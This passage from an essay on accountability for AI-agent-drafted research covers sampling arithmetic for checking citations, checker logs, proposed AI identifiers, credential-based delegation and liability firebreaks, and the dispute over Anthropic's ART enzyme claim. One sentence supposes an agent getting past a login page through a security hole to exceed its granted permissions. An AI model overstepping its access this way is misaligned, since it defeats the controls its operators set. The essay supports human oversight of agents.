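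People can also use Elish's idea as an excuse. LoDuca might have called himself a crumple zone, since he had not used ChatGPT and may not have known that Schwartz had. But he had weeks to read the cases, and nobody forced him to sign. To tell a crumple zone from a careless checker, an investigator can compare how long the check needed with how long the person had, and ask whether the person could have refused to approve the work. Blaming the student in the example would be unfair on both counts, because a proper check would have taken far longer than four hours and a student can seldom refuse a professor.

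### Checking 200 claims

This example uses invented numbers to show how long a proper check takes. An agent drafts a review article with 200 claims, each with a citation. Four of the claims are wrong because the cited papers do not support them. A person needs about six minutes to open a paper and compare it with the claim, so checking all 200 takes 20 hours. The author has one afternoon and spends three hours checking 30 claims drawn at random.

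The sample misses every error if all four wrong claims are among the 170 that the author did not open. The probability of that is:

(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197) ≈ 0.52

So the author finds at least one error only about 48% of the time. To have a 95% chance, the author would have to check 105 claims, which would take ten and a half hours.

Finding no errors in a sample also proves less than most authors would expect. If 17 of the 200 claims were wrong, a random sample of 30 would still contain no errors about one time in 18. An author who finds nothing wrong in 30 randomly chosen claims can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 18 of the 200 are wrong.

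If the author finds one error, they should check the rest before submitting, because one error in 30 suggests six or seven in the whole draft.

The author can use the time better by first marking the claims on which the article's conclusions depend. Suppose there are 40 such claims and one is wrong. Checking all 40 takes four hours and will find the error if the author reads carefully. Checking a random 30 of the other 160 claims takes three more hours and has about a 47% chance of finding at least one of the remaining three errors. After seven hours, the author has found the most important error and has some evidence about the rest. The author should mark the claims without the agent's help, because an agent that misunderstood a paper may also misjudge its importance.

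Another AI model could read all 200 sources and flag doubtful claims. If it flagged 20, including three of the four wrong ones, the author could check all 20 in two hours and remove most of the errors. But the errors it missed would probably be the ones that take understanding to detect, which gave all the models in Liu and colleagues' test the most trouble.

Authors can also reduce the number of errors before anyone checks the work. Anthropic describes a test in which research agents had to retrieve genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the agents a program that fetches records in a fixed way. A database lookup for references works the same way.

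Even a full check can miss errors. If a tired reader notices nine in ten wrong claims, the chance of catching all four in the draft is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An author who spent 20 hours on the draft would still have about a one-in-three chance of publishing at least one error.

### What the author's signature can mean

An author who signs promises to explain and correct any of the 200 claims, and also states that somebody checked them. The author can honestly make that promise after checking 30 claims, or even none, but the statement is true only of the claims that somebody checked. Publishers' standard declarations combine the two, so an author who reviewed the wording of the whole draft but compared only a few claims with their sources may sign without meaning to deceive anyone.

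An accurate declaration for the seven-hour check would read: "An AI agent drafted this review. I compared all 40 claims our conclusions depend on, and a random 30 of the other 160, with the cited papers. I will answer for all 200." Few authors would volunteer this now, because an editor might reject the paper for its 130 unchecked claims, while a rival who checked nothing and signed the standard declaration would get through. Journals could remove that disadvantage by stating the minimum checking they expect, such as checking every claim that supports a conclusion.

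For a review article, I think the minimum should be all 200. Twenty hours is little compared with the weeks an author would have needed to write the article without the agent, and doctors may rely on a sentence that the author considers incidental. Sampling makes more sense when checking everything is impossible, such as when an agent has classified 100,000 images.

A short table kept with the draft can show who checked what. This one uses invented entries from the same example:

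| Claim | What the agent wrote | Checked by | What the checker did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points | R. Osei, 3 March | Read the trial's results table | Correct |
| 58 | No patient had serious side effects | R. Osei, 3 March | Read the full paper | Wrong: two went to hospital; sentence rewritten |
| 91 | 31% of adults have high blood pressure | Nobody | A program confirmed that the survey exists | Not compared with the source |
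| 140 | The effect was larger in women | L. Brandt, 4 March | Read only the abstract | Unclear; claim removed |

A line above the table should give the model and version, the instructions, and the name of the person who set the task. The agent can fill in the claims and citations, but the checkers have to write their own entries, or the table will be unchecked too. At half a minute per claim, this adds 100 minutes to the full check.

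The entry for claim 91 may be the most useful one. If a reader reports that the figure is wrong, the author can see that a program found the survey but no person read it. Investigators would see that the author did not pretend someone had. The table also protects a student like the one with four hours. The student's entries would stop at about claim 40, so the professor would see before submission that about 160 claims remained.

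### Identifiers and permissions for agents

The table works inside one team, but outsiders who come across an agent's work may not know whose agent it was. Several proposals since 2025 are meant to solve this with technical standards.

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes an identifier for AI systems that contribute to research, similar to ORCID, the 16-digit number that distinguishes researchers who share a name. Each AICID record would be public and give the system's name, its model and version, its creation date, and the ORCID of a human operator, who must log in to authorise the record. A journal could store the identifier with the article. If the article turned out to contain fabricated data, an editor could then trace the person responsible.

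One reason for the proposal is Project Rachel, an experiment by Vidal, Monperrus and a colleague. Its fully automated "author", Rachel, published more than a dozen papers, gathered citations and was invited to review for a journal. No database marked Rachel as a machine. Vidal and Monperrus have a working prototype and want a non-profit organisation to run the registry, funded by membership fees from publishers and universities.

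AICID would supply a named person and part of a record. It would not show whether that person checked anything, and an ORCID proves only that someone controls an account. The operator also decides when a new model needs a new identifier, so two papers with the same AICID could come from different systems unless the record keeps every version with its dates. Paper mills would not register. The identifier is therefore most useful for honest researchers with complicated workflows, whose papers may pass through several agents before anyone asks about them.

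The Medicare breach raised a different question, about what an agent may do while it works. In January 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a system of "authenticated delegation" that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A user would issue a signed digital credential that identifies both user and agent and lists what the agent may do. Any service could verify the credential before granting access. For example, a credential presented to a hospital database might show that an agent works for a particular epidemiologist, may read only anonymised records, and loses its permission on Friday.

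That would put the agent's limits in a form that machines can enforce and leave evidence of who granted them. But a credential cannot restrain an agent that bypasses the login page through a security hole, so the operator also needs controls on the agent's side, such as a list of the only websites it can reach.

Agents also increasingly hand work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026 by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, as well as a way to split up a task, and says it needs some basis for trust. The paper recommends that an agent hand over a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise break it into smaller parts until each can be verified. It also recommends that permissions shrink at each step, so that no agent passes on more access than its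 own task requires.

Small error rates add up over a long chain of agents. Suppose a lead agent asks a second agent to search the literature, the second has a third translate the foreign papers, and a fourth writes the summary. If the search, the translation and the summary each introduce errors into 2% of the claims, about 12 of 200 claims will be wrong at the end.

The DeepMind researchers suggest adding "liability firebreaks" to such chains, which are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. They also warn against adding humans to a chain just to absorb liability, as in Elish's crumple zone.

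Their paper proposes a design that they have not yet tested, and parts of it will be hard to apply to research. However finely an agent divides up the work of a review, nobody can verify that the review treats its field fairly in the way they can verify that a quotation appears in a paper. A person who knows the field has to judge it. An agent also cannot accept liability in a way that helps an injured patient, because it has no money to pay with. A firebreak therefore protects people only if it leads to a person or company that has agreed in advance to pay. In a research group, the simplest version is a rule that the agents must stop before the results go into a paper, and that a named author decides whether to include them.

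### When the developer is also the author

Most disputes in this field involve an author who used another company's tool. On 23 September 2026, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding for which Anthropic had developed the model, supplied the tool and employed the authors. Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models, and CRISPR is the bacterial defence system behind much of modern gene editing.

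The company's scientists gave agents running a model called Claude Mythos 5 one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), one agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. After 21.5 hours and 949 sessions without human input, the agents had filed 19 reports for people to read.

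In one report, an agent reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria followed a side path after noticing an evenly spaced, repeating pattern next to an enzyme's gene. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats are read out as a set of distinct short RNAs. They named the system ART and do not yet know what it does for the virus.

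The accompanying preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), meets several conditions for accountable delegation. Six people signed it, and two give email addresses for questions. The agents had a defined task. The company has transcripts of the sessions, which the preprint uses as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. A few experts can manage to read 19 reports, and laboratory work tested the most important one.

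Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Irish Times. His team had not published its findings, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. He raised the possibility that Anthropic had used those conversations to train later models. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, the issue for him was whether the AI had reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from his team's work.

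Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

The dispute concerns three claims, and outsiders can check some much more fully than others. Other laboratories can test whether ART exists and what it does. Nobody seems to dispute that it exists.

Whether it was new depends partly on what counts as new. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that the agents flagged a pattern around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Some biologists think spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and the discovery comes when someone works out what the cluster does. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many researchers knew about such systems.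 That also counts somewhat against Mestre's suspicion, since an agent could plausibly notice a pattern on its own if several groups had already noticed it.

The claim about autonomy is the hardest for outsiders to check. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares Anthropic's own descriptions of the work. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The preprint describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. These accounts are consistent if "found" refers only to the search, but someone who read only the announcement would think Claude had done more by itself.

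The transcripts could show whether anyone steered the agents during those 21.5 hours, but not why the scientists chose that brief or whether earlier runs with other briefs had failed. They also wouldn't help with Mestre's main worry, because a log of a model's later work doesn't record what the model learned in training. Checking that would require examining the training data, which Anthropic holds along with the transcripts.

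A company in this position has less room to shift blame than any other author, because it cannot say that the tool's maker misled it or that the terms of use were unclear. There is no responsibility gap, but no independent party is there to hold the company to account. The authors' employer sells the model that the paper praises, and the company published the preprint on its own website, so no outside editor can add a warning or retract it. If no federal money paid for the work, no university or US agency has a duty to investigate it either.

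COPE says editors should not decide cases about their own papers. Following the same principle, Anthropic could let reviewers it does not employ see the session transcripts, the earlier briefs and the relevant training records, and publish their conclusions. Dartmouth did something similar when it asked a panel that included an outside forensics specialist to examine its provost's use of AI. The reviewers could keep trade secrets and users' conversations confidential.

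Scientists who use an AI tool from a company that also does research in their field can partly protect themselves by checking whether the terms allow training on their conversations, posting a dated preprint early, and keeping a log of what they told the tool and when. Mestre has gone further and stopped using Claude.
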